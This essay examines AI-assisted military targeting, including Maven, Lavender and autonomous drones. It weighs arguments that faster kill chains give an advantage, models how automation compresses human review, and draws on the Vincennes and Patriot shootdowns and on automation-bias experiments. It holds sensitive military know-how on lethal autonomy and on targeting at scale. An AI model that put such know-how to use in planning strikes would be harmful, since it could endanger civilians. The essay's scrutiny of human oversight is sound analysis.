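| Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | Steered to a locked target | The pilot | Semi-autonomous weapon |
| Russia's V2U | Reportedly searched for targets and attacked them | The drone, according to Ukrainian intelligence | Autonomous weapon, if the account is accurate |
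| The Gospel and Lavender | Proposed buildings and people | The officers who approved them | Decision-support system |
| Maven in Iraq and Syria, 2024 | Marked possible targets in images | Officers | Decision-support system |
| Maven in Iran, 2026 | Combined records, ranked targets and proposed weapons | Commanders | Decision-support system |

Defensive guns such as the Phalanx are the least disputed autonomous weapons in recent fighting. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile that Houthi forces in Yemen had fired towards it. Such a success is weak evidence of how a machine would choose among vehicles on a road, because very few harmless objects fly at a warship as fast as a missile.

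The evidence that machine-assisted targeting helps is strongest for Ukraine, where the software has the narrowest task. A pilot picks the vehicle, the drone only has to follow it for a few hundred metres, and a second drone often films whether it hits. Success is much harder to judge in Gaza, because a strike can destroy the intended house without revealing whether the man inside was a fighter. In Iran, the strike that destroyed the school would have counted as a hit on any measure that only compared the point of impact with the planned coordinates.

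The mistakes also call for different remedies. A better tracker would help a drone that follows a branch instead of a truck, but saving the school would have required correcting its record. Better records would do little to protect a man whom Lavender marked because he had borrowed a fighter's phone, unless someone checked who was carrying it. Neither better tracking nor better records would have helped the families of correctly identified fighters in Gaza or the people whom Russian pilots hunted in Kherson, because the attackers knew whom they were likely to kill.

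## Does faster targeting give an advantage, and what does it risk?

Faster targeting gives a clear advantage when a target would otherwise escape or an incoming weapon would otherwise hit. The advantage is harder to demonstrate in other cases. Software has cut some steps from hours to minutes in exercises, but the published results mostly measure how quickly staffs work and don't show that faster staffs win battles. The main risks are that automated forces could escalate a clash before leaders can intervene, and that a military could strike thousands of targets without getting closer to its aims.

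### The argument for speed

The argument for faster targeting has four premises. Important targets move, so a missile launched after a slow decision may hit an empty road. The side that completes its decisions first gains an advantage. Machines shorten the time that decisions take. Rivals will use such machines, so a country that refuses to will fall behind. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, goes further, claiming that advantage comes less from the amount of force than from the tempo, reliability and coherence with which a military can generate it.

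The premise about moving targets is the easiest to accept. In *Army of None*, a 2018 Carnegie Council talk, Paul Scharre gave the example of North Korea's mobile missile launchers, whose positions nobody can know in advance. But a commander gains little by deciding within ten minutes to bomb a bridge, which will still be there tomorrow. The school in Minab was also stationary, so the attackers would have lost almost nothing by deciding more slowly.

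### Boyd's loop

The idea that deciding first gives an advantage comes largely from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot of the Korean War era who became an influential military theorist. He described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. Orienting means working out what the observations mean. For example, the crew of a missile launcher hears a drone, realises that a strike may follow, chooses to hide in a tunnel and drives there. The drone's operators are going through the same steps, and if the crew finishes first, the operators' missile hits an empty road.

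Boyd, in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, advised operating at a faster tempo than the enemy or, better still, getting inside the enemy's loop. The enemy then keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. If the attackers block the tunnel while the launcher is driving towards it, the crew needs a new plan, and by the time it has one, a second drone may be watching the only other road. Boyd expected such an enemy to become confused and finally collapse. His examples included American F-86 fighters against MiG-15s over Korea and the German blitzkrieg of 1940.

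Boyd wanted commanders to save their own time and use up the enemy's. Faster software directly helps only with saving time, while decoys and jamming use up the enemy's, often cheaply. If software needs two minutes to identify each launcher and the enemy has set out 40 inflatable ones, checking them one after another takes 80 minutes.

Popular versions of the OODA loop reduce it to speed. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that they neglect orientation, which depends on experience and culture as well as new information. Boyd thought orientation shaped every other step. *Speed versus Quickness* describes a side that acts faster than its opponent but in the wrong direction, and so helps the opponent. In Boyd's view, the slower side then has the initiative. An army that fires at every decoy within minutes may be making this mistake, because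 each launch uses up a missile and can reveal the launcher's position.

Boyd also left the idea less developed than its fame suggests. According to *Influence strategies*, he first defined the loop on paper in his last briefing, finished in January 1996, and had used the phrase "OODA loop" by itself on only five of his 319 earlier slides. Johnson cites critics who say the loop is too simple and has little use outside air combat, for instance in a civil war or a nuclear crisis. He defends it as a helpful analogy for how commanders and organisations adapt. That is fair, but an analogy can't establish that an army with a 20-minute loop will beat one with a 60-minute loop. A pilot who turns a second too late in a dogfight may die, but the slower side in a war that lasts for months often has time to recover.

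An opponent can also refuse to compete on speed. Scharre described a war game where Western officers discussed their new robots and networks. An officer from a smaller Middle Eastern country said he would train his forces to fight with no electronics, jam everyone else's, and make the Americans fight him in the dark.

### Missiles, launchers and long target lists

Militaries want speed for at least three purposes, and each supports a different amount of automation.

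Faster targeting is most urgent in defence against missiles. A warship's radar may first detect a missile skimming the waves when it comes over the horizon, roughly 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile would take about a minute and a half to arrive, and at 900 metres a second, half a minute. Several missiles may arrive together. In a Carnegie Council transcript, Scharre explains that the Phalanx gun and the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have automatic modes for this reason. In Military Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* (2026), Brigadier General Steven Carpenter said that American forces in Europe need to be able to stop 600 to 1,200 missiles and long-range attack drones every 24 hours. The upper figure averages one every 72 seconds, but an attacker would probably send many at once.

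This is a strong case for automatic defence, but it doesn't justify a drone that searches for targets by itself. A ship's crew must respond before an incoming missile arrives, and may lose the ship if they wait too long. When a drone searches for launchers, its commander has usually chosen when to attack, and usually loses only an opportunity by waiting. The drone also has the harder task of telling launchers from lorries.

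A launcher that is about to fire is a harder case, because destroying it may save a city. Even then, the attackers probably have minutes rather than seconds to act, and they have to judge whether the crew intends to fire. Sensors provide much weaker evidence of intent than of a missile already in the air.

Jamming is a better reason for autonomous attack than speed, but it applies only when a drone has lost its radio link. Operators then can't approve a strike, however much time they have. The drone's designers have to decide beforehand whether it should come home, keep taking pictures, attack targets that people have already chosen, or look for new ones.

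Strikes on fleeting targets need speed too, but a person can still approve them if the other steps are quick enough.

Carpenter also wants his forces to develop, track and pass on at least 1,500 targets a day, or about one every 58 seconds. Officers can work in parallel, so each decision can take longer than that. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing 1,500 targets takes 250 hours, which 32 officers could cover in eight-hour shifts. If an analyst and a lawyer join every review, the total is 96 people.

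Colonel Jeffrey Pickler told Military Times that 1,500 targets a day was "beyond the human scope" and that the answer was AI and automation. He is probably right about searching the sensor data, which he said was more than any headquarters could process by hand. But the arithmetic doesn't support extending his claim to approving targets. The 1,500 figure is also partly a choice, since Carpenter said it was meant to assert dominance, not simply to match the enemy's capabilities.

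### How automation squeezes human review

Suppose a strike on a launcher takes an hour from the start of the search to impact. If software speeds up the first two steps, the pressure on reviewers grows.

| Step | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the launcher | 25 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Identify it | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Human review | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Weapon flight | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
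| Total | 60 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Review as a share of the total | 17% | 53% |

The reviewers work at the same pace as before, but their review now accounts for more than half of the delay. Cutting it from ten minutes to two would have shortened the chain by 13 percent before automation, compared with 42 percent now. An officer who wants a faster chain has few other steps to shorten, because software can't make the missile fly much faster.

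A shorter review helps only if the launcher leaves between nine and 19 minutes after the search begins. If it stays longer, there is time for the full review, and if it leaves sooner, the missile will arrive too late even with no review. The attackers seldom know how long they have, so they may hurry every review in case the launcher is about to leave.

Reviewers can also fall behind. Before automation, a team that found one possible launcher every 25 minutes produced two or three an hour, and one group of reviewers could handle six an hour. If the software finds one every two minutes, the same reviewers receive 30 an hour. The army then has to use five groups of reviewers, let 24 candidates an hour pile up, or spend two minutes on each one instead of ten. The last option needs no extra reviewers, leaves no backlog, and requires no formal change to the rules, since a person still approves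 every strike.

Faster targeting may already be leaving people too little time to catch errors. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported on a September hearing of a human rights commission in the US Congress. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said there that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and questioned whether someone supervising several systems could catch a wrong recommendation in time. She didn't say how much of the time saved came from faster searching and how much from shorter review, and the danger depends on that split.

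### What the exercises measured

The best-known American measurements come from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. Soldiers use Maven Smart System to find practice targets, choose among them, get approval and fire. In the first exercise, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images and found an inflatable tank in the open on a base in North Carolina. The system then passed the target to a Marine missile unit, which hit it. In Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, Brigadier General John Cogbill said that this "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, and that by August 2024 it took less than a minute.

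A first attempt is easy to improve on, and an inflatable tank in the open is an easy target. Much of the improvement may have come from connecting computers that previously couldn't exchange data, rather than from better recognition. Troops would still benefit from speed gained this way, but it doesn't require a machine to judge anything.

Probasco (2024) writes in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and is widely seen as the most efficient in US military history. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors involved in the project and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the 2003 staff were fighting a real war against an enemy who moved and hid, while the corps was shooting at practice targets.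 The paper leaves out details of the system because the military still uses it, so outsiders can't tell exactly which tasks the 20 people took over. But even if the true saving in staff were tenfold rather than a hundredfold, it would be very large.

Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. No exercise is reported to have reached that rate. If 20 people shared the work equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. Alternatively, the corps could add the 96 reviewers from the earlier example, process 1,500 targets a day with ten minutes for each, and still have fewer than 120 people in its cell.

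The US Air Force has published more recent figures from DASH, a series of three experiments in 2025 that compared people with software in planning military operations. In the first, average decision time fell sevenfold, according to Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist quoted in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*. The Department of Defense reported that in the second, the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. DefenseScoop quoted the colonel in charge, John Ohlund, as saying the software's error rates were similar to people's.

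A commander would not have time to read that many options. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 for each problem. At ten seconds per solution, reading the options for a single problem would take 50 minutes. In practice, the commander would read the few that the software ranked highest. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, so about 90 of its 300 solutions to a typical problem would have been invalid. Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised the valid share above 90 percent.

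In the third experiment, teams from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an air strike or protecting a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that software generated plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best software's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people's plans.

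Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best software had reformatted all the briefing data so its program could read it. The 97 percent figure is for the best of several programs, while the 48 percent appears to be for the people in general. None of the programs was ready for operational use, and generating plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

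The advantage may still be real. In war, tired people often face unfamiliar problems, and participants forgot or misremembered parts of a 20-page briefing that the best programs retained in full. But the organisers supplied the facts about weapons and targets, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone had identified a target correctly.

A US-led exercise in Morocco in 2026 covered more of the kill chain. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier had taken three minutes with Maven. A person approved the target before the artillery fired. This is one officer's estimate for one drill, but it is consistent with the other results, and together they are strong evidence that software can greatly shorten planning and data transfer. The main remaining doubts are about accuracy and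 how much time the software would still save if an enemy jammed the network.

### Do rivals leave any choice?

General Dagvin Anderson, who leads US Africa Command, told CBS News that he found the idea of AI taking over lethal responsibilities "ghoulish", but that it would be foolish not to adopt the technology "because our adversaries will". CSIS similarly argues that indefinite caution has its own risks, because Russia is learning from every autonomous weapon it uses in Ukraine. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, carries a related argument that systems relying on people will perform worse as the kill chain becomes faster and more complex.

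Rivals are using software to speed up targeting. Russian theorists have called Ukraine's Delta map a clear advantage, and Russia is building an equivalent named Svod. The evidence that rivals let software decide to attack is much weaker. According to CSIS, nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though Russia's V2U comes closest. Leonguerrero told CBS News that systems able to fire without a human in the loop already exist, but he wouldn't say whether anyone had used them in real operations. He may have been referring to simpler systems than the drone CSIS described.

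Even if a rival removes people from its decisions, copying it may not be the best response. A force that attacks without review should be easier to fool with decoys, and better missile defences would reduce what it gains by shooting first. The premise about rivals is strongest for software that finds and tracks targets, because a force that refused to use it would miss a great deal. It is weaker for the approval step, which in the earlier example takes ten minutes and affects the outcome only if the launcher leaves during a particular ten-minute period.

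Fear of a rival can still shorten reviews on both sides. Annett, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence*, expects decision speed to prove decisive and notes that this emphasis makes shared international norms seem less important. Two governments might both prefer ten-minute reviews, but each might settle for two minutes because it suspects the other of doing so. Neither can easily check the other's review times, which don't show up in satellite images the way launchers do.

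### Escalation between machines

Scharre compared automated warfare with automated share trading, in which programs trade within milliseconds. Their interactions have sometimes caused sudden market crashes that nobody intended. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too fast. Scharre warned of a "flash war", in which opposing weapons react to each other at machine speed, and pointed out that war has no regulator who can halt the fighting.

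He used a real incident to illustrate how it might start. China once seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The United States protested, and China said a low-level person had acted without authorisation and returned the drone. But if the Americans had armed the drone and programmed it to shoot at anyone who seized it, and a Chinese robot had seized it, the machines might have exchanged fire before either government knew about the encounter.

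Scharre himself doubted that a flash war is very plausible with physical weapons, because ships and aircraft move slowly enough for people to begin to react. He worried more about cyberspace, where programs can interact in milliseconds. His distinction is sensible, but the people who react first won't be those who decide whether to go to war. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 100 kilometres in about five and a half minutes. A watch officer can do something useful in that time, but a president can hardly find out what has happened and telephone the other side's leader.

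The danger would be greater if machines acted on predictions. Another War Room (2026) article describes systems that act without a human decision once a forecast crosses a preset level of confidence. Suppose two countries each have a system that fires when it forecasts, with 95 percent confidence, that the other is about to launch. One country moves its launchers out of their base because it fears an attack. The other country's system classifies the movement as preparation for a launch, crosses the threshold, and fires. This could happen even if each system worked as designed and was right in most other situations.

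Johnson argues that governments can't avoid such effects by restricting AI to small tactical decisions. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that failures are most dangerous in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning each part quickly affects the next. A local mistake can then spread before anyone understands it. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't apply equally to all tactical automation. A Phalanx that destroys an incoming missile may slow escalation, because the ship survives and its government has less reason to retaliate. An automatic strike on the ship that fired the missile would probably speed it up.

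Little direct evidence shows how likely any of this is. Scharre relies on an analogy with markets, and Johnson relies on general theories of complex systems. A closer real example is the mistaken American plan to intercept a Chinese ship. People caught the error because the operation took long enough for someone to check.

### Many strikes with little purpose

Even accurate strikes may do little to win a war. In his introduction to *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Grant Hammond stresses that Boyd's real target was the mind of the enemy's leadership. An attacker who could change the leaders' minds might not need to defeat their forces. Hammond adds that a commander with a clear objective, ample resources and an excellent plan can still fail by misunderstanding the wider situation. Scharre, who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, similarly observed that American technology there didn't necessarily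 produce a decisive advantage on the ground, particularly when the aim was to win people over.

Fast targeting makes it easier to mistake activity for progress. Headquarters can count strikes every evening but may need weeks to learn whether they have changed the enemy's plans. At 1,500 targets a day, an army that takes three days to assess a new type of target will have struck another 4,500 before it learns that destroying the first ones made no difference. It will also run short of weapons, because faster targeting doesn't increase the supply, and striking every target once for 30 days would take at least 45,000 weapons.

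Carpenter's strategic aim is to make the consequences of attacking NATO so extreme that no country tries. A visible ability to strike 1,500 targets a day could help deter an attack even if the army never used it. But a government that expects to lose its launchers within minutes has a reason to fire them early in a crisis. Whether faster targeting makes war less likely therefore depends partly on whether the enemy's weapons can survive the first few hours.

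### Using the time to think

Supporters of these systems have a good reply to much of this, which is that the people making the decision can use the minutes that software saves. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in the third DASH experiment, told Henley that AI could free up time "to focus on the human aspects of warfare". Frost said that commanders could use AI to explore a problem instead of trying to solve it in the heat of the moment.

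In the launcher example, searching, identification and weapon flight take nine minutes after automation. If the launcher will stay for an hour, the reviewers can have 51 minutes instead of ten. If it will stay for half an hour, they can have 21 minutes to consider a strike that the old chain could not have carried out. Earlier detection also gives everyone more time, for example when a drone sees the launcher leaving its tunnel rather than with its missile already raised.

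Whether reviewers get the time that faster targeting saves depends on their orders and on what their superiors reward. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among its aims, as Oliverio notes, and Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* describes a push in January 2026 for new ways of fighting at "wartime speed". Before the strike on the Minab school, nobody used the hours that Maven saved to correct the school's record. A commander who wants a different result could allow short reviews only when there is specific evidence that the target is about to leave. In other cases, staff could use the saved time to check a second sensor, get a newer photograph or call someone who knows the area.

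## Can people check machine recommendations in the time they have?

People can catch many mistaken recommendations if they have a few minutes for each one, evidence that didn't come from the same software, and permission to reject it. With only seconds per case they probably catch far fewer, although no public experiment has measured this with officers approving real targets. The most useful evidence comes from two accidents that the US military investigated and from experiments with civilians and cadets. In one accident, the computer had the right data but the crew misreported it, so adding a person to a decision doesn't always make it safer.

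### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists call it an error of commission when an officer approves a strike on a timber lorry because the software marked it as a launcher, and an error of omission when an officer overlooks a real launcher because the software raised no alert.

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting sound advice because it comes from a machine. An officer who once saw the software mistake a bus for a launcher might dismiss its next ten alerts, even if nine of them are right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that people tend to blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction. This may be partly why automation bias gets more attention, although people can also die when a real launcher escapes.

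To notice that the software has mislabelled the timber lorry, an officer needs time to look at more than the label. The officer also needs evidence that the software did not use, such as a picture from a second camera or a report from a nearby patrol, because the same image may mislead both of them. Training helps the officer know that a lorry loaded with pipes can look like a launcher from above. The officer also needs the authority to refuse without first proving the software wrong. Tired people will approve a recommendation if that takes one click and refusing it takes a page of justification.

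### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers, screens and missile controls. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the decision almost second by second.

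The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, and flew towards the ship. A sailor selected it on his screen and checked its identification signal on a separate panel. The panel received signals from one area at a time, and that area didn't move with the selected aircraft. It stayed over the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the sailor probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew associated its code with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced that the approaching aircraft was an F-14. The ship's main system never recorded a military code from the airliner.

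One officer noticed the aircraft climbing and said it might be a commercial flight. The captain acknowledged him, but the F-14 label stayed. Less than a minute before the captain fired, another sailor began to report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the tapes show that it climbed the whole time. The large screens in front of the captain could not display altitude. His air-defence adviser had a small readout on his own console that showed it, but he passed on the reports without looking and later said he "had no reason to doubt them".

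Investigators never fully explained the false reports. Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already sure of what is happening unconsciously bends new information to fit. A simpler possibility is that the sailor read out the aircraft's distance, which really was decreasing, and others heard it as altitude.

The captain had authority to refuse, and he used it when his adviser asked to fire at 20 nautical miles. But he lacked time and a second source. He first heard about the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, while he was directing a gun battle, and General George Crist of Central Command said the captain had less than a minute to make the final decision. The captain's superior, on another ship, agreed to the attack by radio but had no live data link with which to check the report, so he relied on the same mistake. A third ship, USS *Sides*, was also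 tracking the airliner. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless, and people in its control room shouted about a commercial flight, but word of this apparently never reached the captain of the *Vincennes*.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crist thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching, silent and close enough to attack. Crowe was right that a climb didn't prove the aircraft was harmless, but the captain was weighing all the evidence, and the false descent and the false F-14 label both made the aircraft seem more threatening.

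The official investigation doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' use of the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They say that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer, but Crowe wrote that Aegis was never meant to identify an aircraft's type, so there was no such answer to reject. The crew had correct readings of height and speed but reported them wrongly to one another, which is closer to trusting colleagues too much than to algorithm aversion.

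The investigation was limited because the US military was examining its own conduct and did not have the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage. The military blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle, and no American officer or sailor faced discipline. But it was candid about the crew's mistakes, and the tapes contradicted the ship's account. Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the identification panel follow the selected aircraft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defense secretary also promised psychological testing for Aegis operators.

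### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires at missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its software misclassified a British Tornado jet as a radar-attacking missile, and later an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units then shot down both aircraft, killing three crew members. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, nine against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

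Patriot crews had little independent evidence to help them catch these errors. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the electronic system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars and headquarters were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

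That procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile alerts would have been wrong. A crew trained mainly on missile attacks would have had little reason to expect this. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mostly against ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had faded.

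Hawley traces the accidents to decisions made years before the war. Tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but engineers did not fully fix the fault, and operators' training did not include a warning about it. On Hawley's account, the Army taught crews automation bias by drilling them in routines more than in judgment and encouraging "trusting the system without question". It also often gave key positions to inexperienced people. As engineers added automation over the years, the crews' job changed from operating the weapon to supervising it, but their training hardly changed.

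Hawley's account, based on official documents, interviews and observation, is a broad explanation that doesn't establish what each operator was thinking. Automation also did much of what the Army wanted. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. An operator who stopped to question every alert might have let a missile through. The board still recommended more human control and changes to the software, displays and training.

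The two cases went wrong at different points:

| Source of error | *Vincennes*, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Radar data were accurate | Software classified two aircraft as missiles, and the identification system worked badly |
| Display and equipment design | No altitude on the large screens; identification panel did not follow the selected aircraft | Displays suited missile attacks better than crowded skies; weak links to other units |
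| People at the time | False altitude reports; adviser did not check his own console | Crews accepted the wrong classification |
| Earlier decisions | The adviser also had to handle radio reports | Known faults left out of training; routine drills; inexperienced crews |

Better recognition software could have helped the Patriot crews, but it would not have corrected the altitude that sailors were shouting across the *Vincennes*.

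### What experiments have found

Experiments can measure how often people miss machine errors, but most use simple tasks and civilian participants. Accident reports can't establish the rate because nobody investigates the thousands of decisions that go well.

The main early study is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024). Michael Horowitz is the official who oversaw the revision of Directive 3000.09. The study tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right.

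People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The study provides weaker evidence about real experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered its factual questions about AI correctly.

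In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Across all trials with the easier pictures, including those in which the software was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

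The difference is encouraging, but military training may not be the cause. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than chance, so the civilians had good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but five pictures are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

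The paper reports almost identical algorithm aversion in the two groups, at about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is probably far too high. Each cadet saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine versions of the test used AI advice, so 236 cadets should have received AI advice on these pictures about 524 times. The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include trials in which the software agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who keeps an answer that the software has confirmed isn't rejecting its advice. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in a first answer.

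Both experiments resemble only one part of targeting, identifying a single object with a short time limit and a picture guide. Participants didn't have to search old records, judge whether a man with a rifle was a fighter, or weigh the lives of people in the next house. Nobody died if they were wrong, and no commander was waiting for an answer. They also gave their own answer before they saw the software's. On Maven, an officer often sees the yellow box first, which could make the software's label harder to ignore.

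The advice in the experiments was wrong about half the time, which may have made participants more suspicious than officers who use software that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Officers may therefore barely check an alert after a long run of correct ones.

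Evidence on how time pressure affects reliance on automation is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites one experiment in which people relied on automation more when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. Someone in a hurry may accept the machine's answer to save effort, or may ignore it because reading it also takes time. The aircraft test can't settle this because the researchers changed the time limit and also made the pictures harder to see.

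Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They tested cadets rather than serving officers, and they call for tests with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers. The Air Force's DASH experiments did use serving personnel, but they compared plans made by people with plans made by software and didn't measure whether an officer would catch a bad recommendation.

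### Ten reviewers and 10,000 recommendations

Even a modest effect of speed can matter a lot when the number of cases rises. Suppose ten reviewers each work eight hours a day without breaks. They have 4.8 minutes for each recommendation if the software sends them 1,000 a day, and 29 seconds if it sends 10,000.

Assume that 10 percent of recommendations are wrong, and that reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors at the slower pace and 20 percent at the faster one. Nobody has measured these catch rates in real targeting, so they only illustrate how volume and speed together affect the number of errors reviewers miss. The last two rows show what happens if the army hires more reviewers or gets better software.

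| Arrangement | Time per case | Wrong recommendations | Share caught | Wrong approvals a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases, 10 reviewers | 4.8 minutes | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 10,000 cases, 10 reviewers | 29 seconds | 1,000 | 20% | 800 |
| 10,000 cases, 100 reviewers | 4.8 minutes | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| 10,000 cases, 10 reviewers, software wrong 1% of the time | 29 seconds | 100 | 20% | 80 |

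With the same staff and software, reviewing ten times as many cases leads to 40 times as many wrong approvals. If reviewers never reject a correct target, about 2 percent of approved targets are wrong at the slower pace and about 8 percent at the faster pace. That 8 percent is not much better than the 10 percent that would be wrong with no review.

The 20 percent figure may be too pessimistic, since the cadets resisted most wrong advice after seeing each picture for only a few seconds, although they had a simple task and had already chosen an answer. If reviewers caught 60 percent of errors at the faster pace, they would still wrongly approve 400 recommendations a day. Even if speed did not affect their accuracy, they would wrongly approve 200, because there are more cases.

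Better software helps a great deal, even if it makes reviewers complacent. If the reviewers in the last row came to trust the software so much that they caught only 5 percent of its errors, they would approve 95 wrong targets instead of 80, which is still far fewer than 800. The danger is that an army will use the improvement to justify sending the software many more cases, or cases of a kind it handles badly. Getting back to 20 wrong approvals a day at the faster pace, with reviewers catching 20 percent of errors, would require software that is wrong only once in 400 cases.

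The example leaves out algorithm aversion. If reviewers also reject one sound recommendation in ten, they lose 90 real targets a day at the slower pace and 900 at the faster one. An army that sees only the lost targets may blame its reviewers. The example also treats all cases alike, whereas reviewers could pass an isolated tank in seconds and spend half an hour on a building in a town. That would be sensible, but someone has to decide which cases are easy. If the software sorts them, its mistakes will also affect how closely people check its recommendations.

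Some officers may already be working at roughly the faster pace. Israeli intelligence officers described reviews of about 20 seconds in Gaza, although Kahn and colleagues think that reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

### Work's warning about software that advises people to fire

According to Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’*, Robert Work, by then out of office, argued in 2019 that the real danger comes from a computer that analyses intelligence and tells people when to press the "fire" button, especially for nuclear missiles, and not from a robot weapon.

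That summary is the reporter's, and Work's own examples were narrower. In one, which he called "much more alarming" than any individual weapon, an AI system in nuclear command would launch when certain conditions were met. In the other, software in a Chinese command centre predicts an imminent American attack and recommends a pre-emptive strike. He wasn't condemning ordinary targeting software, and he objected to a ban on autonomous weapons partly because he thought it would also prohibit AI that helps analysts and pilots find targets.

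Work was probably right about the scale of the danger. A drone that attacks the wrong truck may kill several people, while a mistaken warning could start a war between nuclear powers. Such a warning would also be harder to check, because an officer can't observe a foreign government's intention to attack next week the way he can look at a truck. The officer on the *Vincennes* who suspected an airliner could at least point to a climbing aircraft on his screen. If the software has drawn on thousands of reports, a commander with ten minutes can read only a few of them, and the software may have chosen which ones.

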